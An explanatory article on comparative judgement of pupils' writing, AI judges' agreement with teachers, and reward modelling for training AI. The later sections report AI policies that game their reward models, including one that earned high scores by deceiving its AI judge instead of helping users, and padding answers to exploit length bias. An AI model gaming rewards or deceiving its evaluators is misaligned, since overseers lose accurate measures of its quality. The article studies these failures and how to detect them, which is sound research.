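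Developers still haven't settled on a way to use strength of preference. Lambert reports that Meta added a margin for it when training Llama 2, then dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the models grew. Most developers still record only the winner of each comparison.

Requiring written reasons can make a judge model worse. Wang and colleagues found that models that had to explain their choice before making it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for similar models that only named the winner. Fein and colleagues found that adding explanations cut accuracy on LitBench from 78% to 72%. Experts' reasons are still useful for checking what they value, but a developer shouldn't assume that training on those reasons will improve the reward model.

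### Models trained on teachers' choices

In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech trained an AI on the choices of teaching assistants in a university probability course. For each student's answer, a teaching assistant saw two pieces of AI-written feedback and could pick one, edit one or write something new. If the assistant edited one or wrote something new, the researchers treated the result as preferred to both suggestions. Between assignments, they used these choices to update the model.

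They used direct preference optimisation, which applies the same loss as a reward model but defines a text's score as a constant times the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the trained model's probability of writing the text divided by the starting model's. Raising the score of the preferred feedback therefore makes the trained model more likely to write similar feedback.

Ten current or former members of the course staff then compared feedback without knowing its source. They preferred feedback from the fairly small trained model in 56.8% of cases and from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o in 40.2%, and rejected both in the rest. They also rated the trained model's feedback as more insightful, at 3.13 out of 5 compared with 2.79 for GPT-4o. A model trained only to imitate past feedback scored 2.82, so training on preferences seems to have made the feedback more insightful.

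In the course itself, assistants wrote their own feedback for 49% to 71% of answers in the four rounds without technical faults. Once preference training had begun, they chose the trained model's suggestions more often than GPT-4o's in those rounds, but by as little as 1.5 percentage points. Only one assistant graded each problem, so the judgments didn't come from a pooled panel, and the model could easily have learned one person's style on bootstrapping and another's on combinatorics. Woodrow and colleagues didn't measure whether students learned more.

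*LearnLM* (2024) describes a tutoring model that Google trained with a separate reward model. Raters judged answers by how well they followed teaching instructions, such as not to give away the solution, and Google mixed these judgments with the general preference data for its Gemini models. The resulting reward model helped the tutor follow such instructions much more than imitation training did, apparently because the raters' choices captured fine distinctions that are hard to demonstrate.

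Educators had their clearest role in the evaluation, where some played students in conversations with two AI tutors and others reviewed the transcripts, with about three reviewers for each pair. On average they preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Gemini model it was based on. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) reports a repeat of the exercise with newer systems, in which 206 experts made 4,306 assessments of 1,333 pairs of conversations. A Bradley-Terry model ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first of five models for teaching quality.

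When asked which conversation had better helped them reach their learning goal, the educators who had played the students ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro level with OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. The experts who read the same conversations put Gemini clearly ahead. In comments on the other models, including ChatGPT-4o, educators complained that these models tended to hand over complete solutions, and one remarked that a lazy student would have loved it. A reward model trained on the role-players' choices could learn to reward doing students' homework for them, even though every judge was an experienced teacher.

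## How closely AI judges agree with teachers

Unlike Woodrow and colleagues' feedback model, which learned from teaching assistants' choices, the AI judges that No More Marking added to its comparative judgement sessions in 2025 don't learn from teachers. No More Marking gives a large language model some criteria for good writing, shows it two scripts and asks which is better. The results therefore show how closely a ready-made model agrees with teachers, but not how well a reward model could learn their standards.

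Schools can choose any mix of AI and teacher judges, but No More Marking recommends 90% AI and 10% teachers. With that mix, according to the company's *AI-enhanced Comparative Judgement*, teachers judge each essay twice and the AI judges it 18 times. For 100 essays, teachers make 100 of the 1,000 comparisons, and the software fits one scale to all 1,000. By June 2026, No More Marking had assessed about 500,000 pieces of writing using both human and AI judges.

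No More Marking first asked language models to mark scripts one at a time, but they made baffling errors. The company's *Superintelligent judges* describes a test in which a model compared pairs of stories instead, and changed 23% of its decisions when the researchers swapped the order within each pair. Teachers hardly have this bias, choosing the script on the left in 51% of 37 million decisions. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment* reports that the company now has the AI make every decision twice to remove the effect of position.

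### The company's figures

No More Marking's main claim is that its AI agrees with teachers almost as often as teachers agree with each other. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and chief executive, report that two teachers agree about 85% of the time and that the AI agrees with a teacher 82–83% of the time.

The largest set of results comes from No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, which covers about 70,000 pieces of writing by 11- to 14-year-olds at 177 schools. The AI agreed with 83% of the teachers' 133,983 decisions. In an earlier trial with 5,251 pupils, the figure was 81%, while teachers in the previous assessment of that year group had agreed with each other 87% of the time.

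No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that the AI did less well in the company's first national history assessment, where it agreed with 77% of teachers' decisions. That could be a poor result or close to the best possible one, depending on how often history teachers agree with one another.

No More Marking counts a teacher's decision as an agreement if the teacher chose the script with the higher final score. It doesn't check whether an AI judge chose the same script from the same pair. The final scores come from a scale fitted mostly from AI decisions. The scale averages out the AI's random errors, which makes agreement more likely. The teacher's own decision also helped to set the two scores, but it was only one of about 20 for each script.

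### What 85% agreement allows

Suppose that every pair is equally hard, and that each teacher has a probability p of choosing the script most teachers would choose. If their errors are independent, two teachers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.85

The solution is p = 0.92. A perfect model, which always made the consensus choice, would agree with a single teacher 92% of the time. A model that agreed with teachers 85% of the time would be no closer to the consensus than one ordinary teacher, and would pick the wrong script in 8% of pairs.

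Real pairs vary in difficulty, which lowers the ceiling on agreement. At the other extreme, 70% of pairs would be so obvious that every teacher agrees, and the other 30% would be toss-ups on which two teachers agree half the time. Two teachers would again agree on 85% of pairs overall, but because nobody can predict a toss-up, even a perfect model would agree with a single teacher only 85% of the time.

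The middle row of the table assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, scores follow a bell curve and the software picks pairs at random.

| Difficulty of the pairs | Ceiling for a perfect model | Shortfall at 83% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 92% | 9 points |
| Bradley-Terry with a bell curve of scores | 89% | 6 points |
| 70% obvious, 30% toss-ups | 85% | 2 points |

Different AI judges can therefore have the same 83% agreement rate. If all pairs are equally hard, the AI disagrees with the teachers' consensus on about 11% of them. If the pairs are either obvious or toss-ups, it gets only about 3% of the obvious ones wrong. To find out which case is closer to the truth, the company could ask several teachers to judge the same pairs, then test the AI on those where they clearly agree.

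The company's way of counting also makes 85% an easy benchmark for the AI. The company compares each teacher with a pooled AI scale, so the equivalent human figure would compare each teacher with a scale pooled from many other teachers. That figure should be higher than the agreement between two individual teachers. If the company's 85% already comes from a pooled human scale, then it is roughly the ceiling, and the AI falls two or three points short of it.

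### Small and large disagreements

In the assessment of 70,000 pieces of writing, teachers and the AI disagreed on 22,913 decisions. Scores run from about 300 to 700 points. In half of the disagreements, the two pieces being compared were within 15 points of each other. In 90% they were within 45 points, and in 97% within 67. They were more than 80 points apart in only 324 disagreements, or 0.24% of all the teachers' decisions.

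Ordinary inconsistency would produce a similar pattern. If scripts vary widely in quality, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 90% of upsets, where the lower-rated script wins, will have gaps within about three times their median gap, and 97% within four to five times. The company's figures give ratios of 3.0 and 4.5. Most of the disagreements therefore look like close calls, which suggests that the true ceiling on agreement is below 92%. But a moderate bias in the AI would also mainly affect close pairs, because only a large bias can reverse a wide gap.

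Christodoulou reviews the biggest disagreements after each assessment and says that most come from teachers who clicked the wrong button or were misled by bad handwriting. In the first trial, some teachers rechecked their decisions and accepted that the AI was probably right.

The AI works from a typed transcription of the handwriting, and transcribing introduces errors. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that the transcription sometimes improves a pupil's work by adding sense that wasn't there. The company said then that it had not yet found a major disagreement in which the AI's judgment itself was wrong. A month later, No More Marking's *What to do if you spot an AI error* acknowledged a small number of errors in the AI's judgment, typically when a pupil had written something unusual, such as a few lines instead of an essay. The company doesn't use AI to judge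 the youngest pupils' writing because their handwriting is too hard to transcribe.

It would be more convincing if outside teachers reviewed the disputed pairs without knowing which script the AI had preferred. Even that review would miss pairs where the AI and the teacher made the same mistake.

### Scores from one session to the next

If AI judges measure writing ability, their scores should predict how the same pupils do in other writing assessments. Of the pupils in the first trial, 2,297 had also taken an assessment the previous September, before the company offered AI judges. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.65. Scores from two earlier assessments with human judges had a correlation of 0.58, but those assessments took place at different times, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI was better.

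This is still some of the company's best evidence because the September scores came from teachers, so a preference shared only by AI judges could not have raised the correlation. The method of judging seems to matter too. When the company asked AI to mark single scripts, scores correlated at only 0.5 from one assessment to the next, compared with 0.7 or more for human comparisons.

In autumn 2025, almost half of the schools in an assessment of seven- and eight-year-olds chose to use AI judges, and the rest used only teachers. The average score was 493 in both groups. About 23,000 of the pupils had taken a similar assessment eight months earlier, judged entirely by teachers, and No More Marking found that their earlier and later scores correlated highly in both groups. Christodoulou and Wheadon call this kind of split a natural experiment, but schools that choose AI may differ from those that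 don't.

The groups differed in one respect, the spread of their scores. The standard deviation was 39 points with AI judges and 46 with teachers, so fewer pupils got very high or very low scores from the AI. The company isn't sure why. Less random error would narrow the spread, but it could explain the whole difference only if error made up at least 28% of the variance in the teachers' scores, which is more than an SSR of 0.8 allows. The AI may also be understating real differences between pupils, or the schools that chose it may have had more similar pupils.

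New Zealand's exam authority has seen a similar pattern in its automated scoring of students' writing. A review by NZCER (2026), a research council, found the system comparable with human markers, but its scores were slightly lower on average and less spread out. A correlation doesn't show this narrower spread, because the pupils stay in the same order. When grades depend on fixed score cutoffs, though, fewer pupils would reach the top grade.

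### Why AI judges agree with one another

Christodoulou and Wheadon report that AI judges tend to agree with each other more than human judges do, and that sessions with AI judges usually have higher reliability. They also point out that consistency alone doesn't make the scores valid.

A study led by the University of Cambridge found a similar pattern when several AI systems marked 761 psychology essays from three universities. The systems' marks were much closer to each other than to the human marks.

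Agreement between AI judges is good evidence of accuracy only if their errors are independent. Suppose two AI judges agree on 95% of pairs, and all the pairs are equally hard. If their errors were independent, each would match the consensus 97% of the time and agree with a single teacher about 90% of the time. If they agree with teachers only 83% of the time, they must share some preferences that teachers don't have.

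Preferences that AI judges share can distort scores even when two essays are equally good. If every AI judge chooses the essay with the more elaborate vocabulary whenever a pair is close, each decision is defensible, but together they raise the score of every pupil who writes that way. A panel of teachers would split on those pairs, so the essays' scores would stay close.

More decisions from the same model would raise SSR without removing this bias, just as more decisions from one teacher would. Two human decisions per script are too few to correct the score. Suppose teachers would prefer an unconventional story in 15 of 20 comparisons, but the AI would prefer it in only half. If the AI made 18 of the comparisons and teachers made two, the story would win, on average, nine of the AI's and 1.5 of the teachers', for a total of 10.5 instead of 15.

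The human decisions are more useful for detecting a problem, but it may not show in the overall agreement rate. If the AI misjudged a kind of script that made up 2% of the total, about 4% of pairs would include one. If agreement on those pairs fell from 83% to 50%, the overall rate would drop by little more than one percentage point. A national session has enough teacher decisions to detect the problem, but only if someone checks agreement separately for different kinds of writing. A single school might have only a handful of decisions about such scripts.

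Teachers' decisions may also stop being an independent check. No More Marking's *Monitoring AI Agreement* (2025) explains that infit is unreliable when teachers make only a few comparisons, and advises schools to monitor each teacher's agreement with the AI instead. A teacher who notices qualities that the AI misses will then look like a poor judge. Teachers who know about this measure may choose the script they expect the AI to prefer.

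AI developers face the same problem if they replace human annotators with AI judges. Ten AI judges with the same preferences might vote 10–0 on a pair that would split a panel of experts 6–4. A soft label based on their votes would train the reward model to predict unanimous agreement on a pair that divides experts.

### When AI gives marks instead

Universities are mostly interested in AI that marks one essay at a time. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of marking on 50 first-year bioscience essays. They asked two versions of ChatGPT to mark each essay out of 100 on seven criteria, and combined those marks into an overall mark. They tried four approaches with each version, from supplying only the mark scheme to adding human marks and feedback as a guide.

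The human average was 66.1. Seven of the eight combinations gave a higher average, by up to 7.3 marks, and the other was 3.6 marks lower. Errors on individual essays were much larger. The AI's overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it.

The AI also gave weak essays too many marks and strong essays too few. According to the fitted model, the AI would give about 66 to an essay that a human marker gave 50, and about 67 to one that a human gave 80. Adding human marks and feedback to the instructions helped only a little.

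Only one person had marked each essay, so some of the mismatch must come from human error. If half of the variation in the human marks were noise, even a perfect AI marker's scores would rise by only about half a mark for each extra human mark. But the AI's marks rose by just 0.04, far too little for noise in the human marks to explain. When the older version of the AI marked 15 of the essays five times, its overall marks were almost the same each time, with an agreement of 0.97 out of 1, so averaging repeated marks would have made little difference.

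These results don't contradict No More Marking's. Generosity towards all essays cancels out when two are compared, so an AI that gives almost every essay a mark in the sixties may still be able to tell which of two is better. The bioscience essays were also longer and more specialised than most school writing, and both versions of ChatGPT were already old when the study appeared in August 2026.

### What regulators and universities accept

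Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the only marker in the qualifications it regulates, because its rules require human judgment. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as promising for checking human markers and training new ones, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". A student who challenges a grade needs to know why the work earned its mark, but an AI's explanation may not reflect how the AI chose the mark.

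Williamson's working paper for Ofqual, *Principles of AI use in marking*, also explains why high agreement with human marks wouldn't be enough to show that an AI marks well. It cites guidance that gaps between AI and human marks are "not parallel" to gaps between two humans. Two people differ mostly because of their individual quirks, but an AI may also differ from people systematically, which could be unfair to a particular group of students. The AI could even match human marks by relying on features unrelated to the skill the exam is meant to test.

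Williamson doesn't rule out AI marking in principle, but wants evidence for each qualification, and more of it when the AI is the only marker. No More Marking's results come mainly from school assessments with much lower stakes than a GCSE, so they don't meet that standard for national exams. Its recommended system is also close to one that Williamson considers difficult, in which people check only a sample of the AI's work. If a teacher finds one clear error and nobody can explain it, the exam board has to decide whether to mark every script again.

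Keeping people involved in AI marking is difficult. Jisc, which provides digital services to UK colleges and universities, began a year-long trial of AI marking and feedback tools in 2025 and required a person to oversee every use. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) reports two risks. The AI's feedback may steer educators' own judgment, or they may glance at it and click "next". The second risk arises partly because the tools are meant to save time, and an educator who checks everything carefully saves very little. In Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026), the trial's organiser said that a role for AI in marks that count towards a qualification was "a long way off".

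One approach that worked in the trial was for educators to read the student's work and make notes before seeing the AI's feedback. Comparative judgement has a similar safeguard built in, because a teacher comparing two scripts has no AI draft to approve. It saves time by reducing the number of judgments teachers make, though they still make each one themselves.

No More Marking (2026) has since applied this idea to practice GCSE exams, in a pilot with 14 secondary schools. AI judges first compared the answers to produce a scale. Teachers then marked a sample, typically the equivalent of six or seven scripts each, using the exam board's mark scheme and without seeing the AI's marks. The company used the teachers' marks to correct any general harshness or generosity in the AI's scale and to bring individual scores closer to the human ones. When a teacher and the AI differed widely, the system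 flagged the answer for a senior marker, who made the final decision.

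## What the scores reward, and what happens when an AI is trained to raise them

Agreement between judges, whether teachers or AI systems, doesn't show if they are rewarding good arguments or neat handwriting. To find out, researchers have asked judges for their reasons and altered scripts to see whether the scores change.

### The reasons judges give

Lesterhuis (2018), in *When teachers compare argumentative texts*, studied how Flemish teachers explained their choices. Their reasons ranged from the quality of the argument to whether the text had a title. In *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores*, the larger study that sorted 64 judges into four types, judges mentioned argument after 57% of comparisons and organisation after 56%, but grammar and spelling after only 19% and layout after 17%.

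Those figures are reassuring, but judges who know that handwriting shouldn't count have a good reason not to mention it, and they may not notice its influence. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements?* describes earlier exam-board pilots in which judges seldom mentioned superficial features but used blank answers to tell scripts apart. An editorial in Research Matters, a Cambridge journal on exams, points out that first impressions of people are also quick, holistic and intuitive, and argues that comparative judgement (CJ) has to give the right result for the right reasons.

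### An experiment with rewritten scripts

*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (Chambers and Cunningham, 2022) tested four features that should have made no difference. The study used 40 scripts, ten for each feature, from a GCSE physical education exam that gave no marks for spelling, punctuation or grammar. Volunteers copied the scripts out by hand.

For three of the features, each volunteer made a faithful copy of a script and a second copy with one kind of change: crossings-out removed, spelling and grammar corrected, or some answers that had earned no marks left blank. For handwriting, the researchers compared a hard-to-read original with a clear copy. Both versions of a script deserved the same mark under the mark scheme.

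Ten experienced examiners then ranked the scripts, mixed with scripts from the previous year, in packs of four. No examiner saw both versions of the same script. One logit was worth about five of the exam's 60 marks. The ranges in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Change to the script | Effect in logits | 95% range | Effect in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidier presentation | +0.19 | −1.3 to +1.7 | +1 |
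| Clearer handwriting | +0.93 | 0.0 to +1.9 | +5 |
| Corrected spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.25 | −0.5 to +1.0 | +1 |
| Blanks instead of wrong answers | −1.04 | −1.9 to −0.2 | −5 |

On these figures, a script with blanks would lose 74% of its comparisons with an otherwise identical script that had wrong answers in the same places. An earlier experiment by Bramley found an effect of about two marks in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

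The handwriting effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also chose scripts that were hard to read, so ordinary differences in handwriting may matter less. Part of the effect may be unavoidable, since an examiner can't give credit for an answer they can't read. But one examiner admitted that "sometimes you get put off by kids' writing".

Chambers and Cunningham conclude that presentation and spelling didn't affect the judges. Other CJ studies also found that spelling had little influence, so that part of the conclusion is fairly safe. The evidence on presentation is much weaker, because with ten scripts the experiment could have missed an effect larger than the one for handwriting.

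### Whether longer essays win

Benton and Gallacher worried that judges in a hurry might use length as a shortcut, so they estimated the word counts of their 150 GCSE essays. Very short essays scored below average, but very long ones did no better than essays of ordinary length. The pattern was similar for the CJ scores, the average of the 17 markers' marks and the principal examiner's marks. CJ therefore favoured long essays no more than marking did, at least when the judges were experienced markers of that exam.

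In a mathematics study cited by Jones (2024) in *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, students who wrote more did get higher CJ scores, as did students who used numbers and graphics. That may be fair, because a fuller explanation of a mathematical idea is often a better one. A correlation can't distinguish a bias towards length from a preference for what the extra words contain. Researchers could test this by padding some scripts without adding content, but neither of these studies did that.

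### Whether a varied panel has the right standard

Supporters of CJ argue that a varied panel covers more of what makes writing good than any one judge does. The Dutch-language essay study supports this. Its most narrowly focused judges mentioned the use of sources after only 6% of comparisons, while two other types of judge mentioned it after about a third. Pooling all the judges' decisions gives the use of sources some weight without letting it dominate.

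It may be hard to recruit judges of different types, since neither occupation nor years of experience predicted a judge's type. Including different types can also lead the scores to reward features that a school doesn't want to reward. The nine judges with the broadest focus mentioned layout after 49% of comparisons, while no other type did so after more than 15%.

Kelly and colleagues object that a panel can reach a reliable consensus on the wrong standard. In McMahon and Jones's chemistry study, students and teachers both judged accounts of an experiment. Students valued factual recall and teachers valued scientific explanation, but the reliability was almost the same (0.89 for students and 0.87 for teachers).

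Jones replies that researchers have tested CJ's validity rather than assumed it. In one study, scores for pupils' explanations of fractions were related to their understanding of the concepts but not to their skill with procedures. In another, people who had never studied calculus judged undergraduates' calculus answers, and their scores matched the experts' less closely than other students' scores did. These are good tests, but each covers one task and one kind of judge. A post on Loughborough University's blog largely agrees with the critics that expert authority would be a weak basis for major reforms.

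Kelly and colleagues also argue that holistic judgments are hard to audit. A student who challenges a mark can see which points the marker credited, but a CJ record shows only that certain judges preferred other scripts. Pollitt answered that the record of comparisons is an audit trail, and that an exam board could send a disputed script for more comparisons. The critics reply that more comparisons don't make the judges' reasons acceptable. The handwriting experiment supports them, because if poor handwriting lowers a script's score by a logit, another 20 judges will probably confirm the low score.

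Marking is less transparent than it looks, though. The same critics cite research in which examiners reconsidered their marks after seeing the total. Comparing scripts on each criterion separately, as Gray and colleagues propose, would at least show students where their work was weak, but handwriting could still influence the judges on every criterion.

### How surface features enter a reward model

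A reward model can learn from anything in the text that helps predict which answer people chose. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer answers are over-represented among chosen answers, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew towards length. It also cites a finding that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the strongest predictors of human preference. Agreement is less of a problem in exam judging, because pupils seldom know what the judge believes.

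*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds bullet lists, jargon and vague statements that cover many points without detail. It suggests that reward models may favour lists because the answers annotators prefer contain more of them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also examines paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. Many of these features are useful in the right place. A list makes a recipe easier to follow, but a reward model that learns to favour lists there may also favour them in a letter of condolence.

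Length bias is hard to correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the length of correct answers while keeping the question the same, and found a length-related bias in every reward model it tested. An older model usually chose a long correct answer over a wrong one, but did no better than chance when the answers had their normal lengths. Some newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias and could prefer a short wrong answer to a correct one.

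Balancing the lengths of winners and losers worked well for LitBench's stories, although its test pairs were balanced too. In other research that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, balancing weakened the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy. It also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* itself argues that correcting one bias redirects the policy's training towards others.

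*BiasReducer* (2026) offers a way to check for the problem. It selects pairs from real votes on chatbot answers in which people preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will do badly on these pairs. However, a model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so a developer should also test the reward model on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

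### Why training on a score makes its errors matter more

Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that the reliability is 0.7, so quality accounts for 70% of the variance in scores. If quality and error both follow bell curves, then

expected quality = 0.7 × score

with both measured from the average. An answer chosen because it scores 3 units above average is therefore expected to be only 2.1 units better than average. The other 0.9 is luck. The errors average zero across all the answers, but anyone who picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors.

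The table shows what happens when a developer generates more answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The unit is the standard deviation of the scores.

| Answers generated | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 |

The gap between score and quality grows from 0.46 to 0.97, but quality still rises. With random error of this kind, selection improves quality by less than the scores suggest. Quality falls when the errors follow a pattern that a policy can learn to exploit.

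Suppose, for example, that a reward model has learned from its judges to add 0.41 logits each time an answer doubles in length, and that padding an answer to twice its length makes it 0.2 logits worse. Each doubling through padding then raises the score by a net 0.21 logits while lowering the quality by 0.2.

The GCSE essays ran from roughly 200 to 900 words, just over two doublings, so this bias could shift their scores relative to one another by at most about 0.9 logits. A policy can keep lengthening its answers beyond that range. After five doublings, its score is about one logit higher even though its answers are one logit worse. The original reliability figure doesn't reflect this problem, because nobody had padded the answers used to calculate it.

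Teaching to the test is a slower version of this problem. A physical education teacher who read about the rewritten scripts could tell pupils never to leave a blank. If CJ scores decided the grades, a pupil who would otherwise have left many blanks might gain the equivalent of five marks without learning anything about the subject. But pupils get few attempts at an exam and don't see a score after each one, while a policy makes many thousands of attempts and receives a score for every one. No More Marking has failed to find ways to game its AI judges, but a policy could still learn one, because training strengthens whatever scored well and nobody has to think of the trick in advance.

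### Policies that fool the judge they trained on

In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect by treating one AI judge as the true standard and training a policy on a weaker imitation of it. As training went on, the imitation's scores kept rising but the true standard's eventually fell, a result known as over-optimisation. More recent experiments test whether better judges prevent it.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard. It scored answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Each smaller judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

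Some of the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, and every policy trained on one of these judges over-optimised. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but no judge prevented the fall.

The small judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers gave little indication of which judges would fail. In the table, agreement runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and judge sizes are in billions of parameters.

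| Small judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Size 14, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell |
| Size 14, no reasoning, given written criteria | 0.90 | Fell |
| Size 8, reasoning without examples from gpt-oss-120b | 0.86 | Fell |
| Size 4, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b's examples | 0.86 | Rose |

The policy in the last row got its high scores by deceiving gpt-oss-120b rather than by helping the user, which the researchers discovered when they read its answers. Checking a policy with a stronger AI judge can therefore miss the failure it is meant to catch, so people need to read some of the answers too.

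Comparing answers instead of scoring them didn't prevent over-optimisation. One small judge without reasoning chose the same winner as gpt-oss-120b in 90% of pairs, but the policy trained on its choices still over-optimised. Training also took about six times as long, because the judge had to compare every answer with several others. An AI judge that agrees with teachers 83% of the time may be good enough to rank existing essays, but that figure doesn't show whether a policy trained on its choices would over-optimise.

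### Fresh feedback on the policy's own answers

A reward model can't learn to penalize a trick from old judgments if none of the judged answers contained it. The obvious remedy is to pause training periodically, have experts judge the policy's latest answers, and update the reward model with their judgments.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks, using a stronger AI model in place of a human expert. (Benton here is Joe Benton of Anthropic, not the exam researcher.) In the first task, a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 commented on them in detail and scored them out of 100. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI safety experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

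Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans, but used on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. The researchers then replaced the expert with a weaker judge, built from the same model as the policy, and measured how much of that improvement remained.

| How the weaker judge learned the expert's standards | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Same instructions as the expert, no feedback | 8% | 39% |
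| Written criteria, revised during training | 35% | 35% |
| Further training on the expert's written feedback, repeated during training | 80–100% | 100% |

The first row shows the best result before the expert's scores began to fall, so getting that result depends on someone stopping the training in time.

Written criteria helped only a little. For the stories, the first set helped but later revisions added little, and for the plans, criteria did no better than the original instructions. In the other experiment, criteria also raised a judge's agreement but did not prevent over-optimisation. A policy can learn to satisfy the listed criteria, much as England's planned checklist for children's writing encouraged teachers to tick boxes.

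The expert's written reasons made a large difference. When the researchers trained the weaker judge on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in their most thorough version, the policy over-optimised within 200 training steps after every update. Judges trained on the written comments held up much longer, and comments alone worked as well as comments with scores. In earlier experiments on LitBench and HelpSteer2, making a judge model explain its choices lowered its accuracy on fixed pairs. Those experiments didn't test whether the explanations made the judge harder to exploit, which may matter more to a developer who plans to train a policy on that judge.

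Ye and Benton also tried to choose the most informative answers for the expert to review. Answers on which the weaker judge was uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, were no more useful than randomly chosen ones for writing criteria or picking examples for the judge. A developer using these methods can therefore take a random sample, which also gives a fair estimate of the policy's performance.

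These results come from two tasks, with only one or two runs of each method. The AI expert also measured the improvement, so if a policy had learned to deceive it, the deception would appear as success in the figures. Real experts would cost far more. The version of the further training that needed the fewest expert reviews kept about 80% of the improvement for stories, but it still began with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 at each update. At the GCSE markers' pace of about seven minutes per 500 words, the first 3,000 stories would take 700 hours, not including time for detailed comments. Members of a human panel would also disagree with each other more than a single AI expert disagrees with itself, and their standards might change during a long project. Neither experiment tested fresh pairwise comparisons by a panel of people.

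### Limits on training

When Liu and colleagues trained policies on the judges that didn't reason, they added the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, but the policies still over-optimised. Such a penalty can slow a policy down, but it applies equally to real improvements and to tricks.

Ordinary training on winners and losers doesn't limit how far apart a reward model can score two good answers. If some good answers share a shortcut feature, the reward model may give them exceptionally high scores, and the policy will learn to produce that feature. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in a reward model for AI-generated video. Annotators passed or failed single videos, and the researchers trained the model to score every passing video above every failing one while keeping the scores of passing videos close together. They report that this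 made the policy exploit the reward model's flaws less.

The method suits a standard with a clear threshold, such as whether the people in a video have deformed bodies. Annotators agreed more on pass-or-fail decisions than on comparisons, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.49 and 0.35 respectively. But a school that used the method to separate good essays from excellent ones would lose much of the information it needs.

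A developer can also stop training when quality starts to fall. Ye and Benton usually checked 100 answers with the expert every 50 steps when they used criteria or examples. Frequent checks are important because over-optimisation proved hard to reverse. The fall came at different points in different runs, so a developer can't choose a safe number of steps in advance. Stopping early doesn't fix a weak judge, and for the stories it preserved only 8% of the possible improvement.

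People could make these checks by comparing the policy's latest answers with answers from an earlier stage of training, without knowing which is which. If the two versions are equally good, each should win about half the time. With 100 independent comparisons, the standard error is five percentage points, so it would be fairly easy to see if the latest version's win rate fell to 40%. Detecting a fall to 45% with the same confidence would take 400 comparisons.

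The people who make the checks should not be the ones whose choices trained the reward model. If the original panel liked long answers, it would probably approve of the padding it had taught the policy to add. A new panel may share that taste, so the developer should include some pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other. If the judges keep choosing the padded copy, more of their judgments will reinforce the bias, so the developer needs to change the instructions or the panel before training continues.
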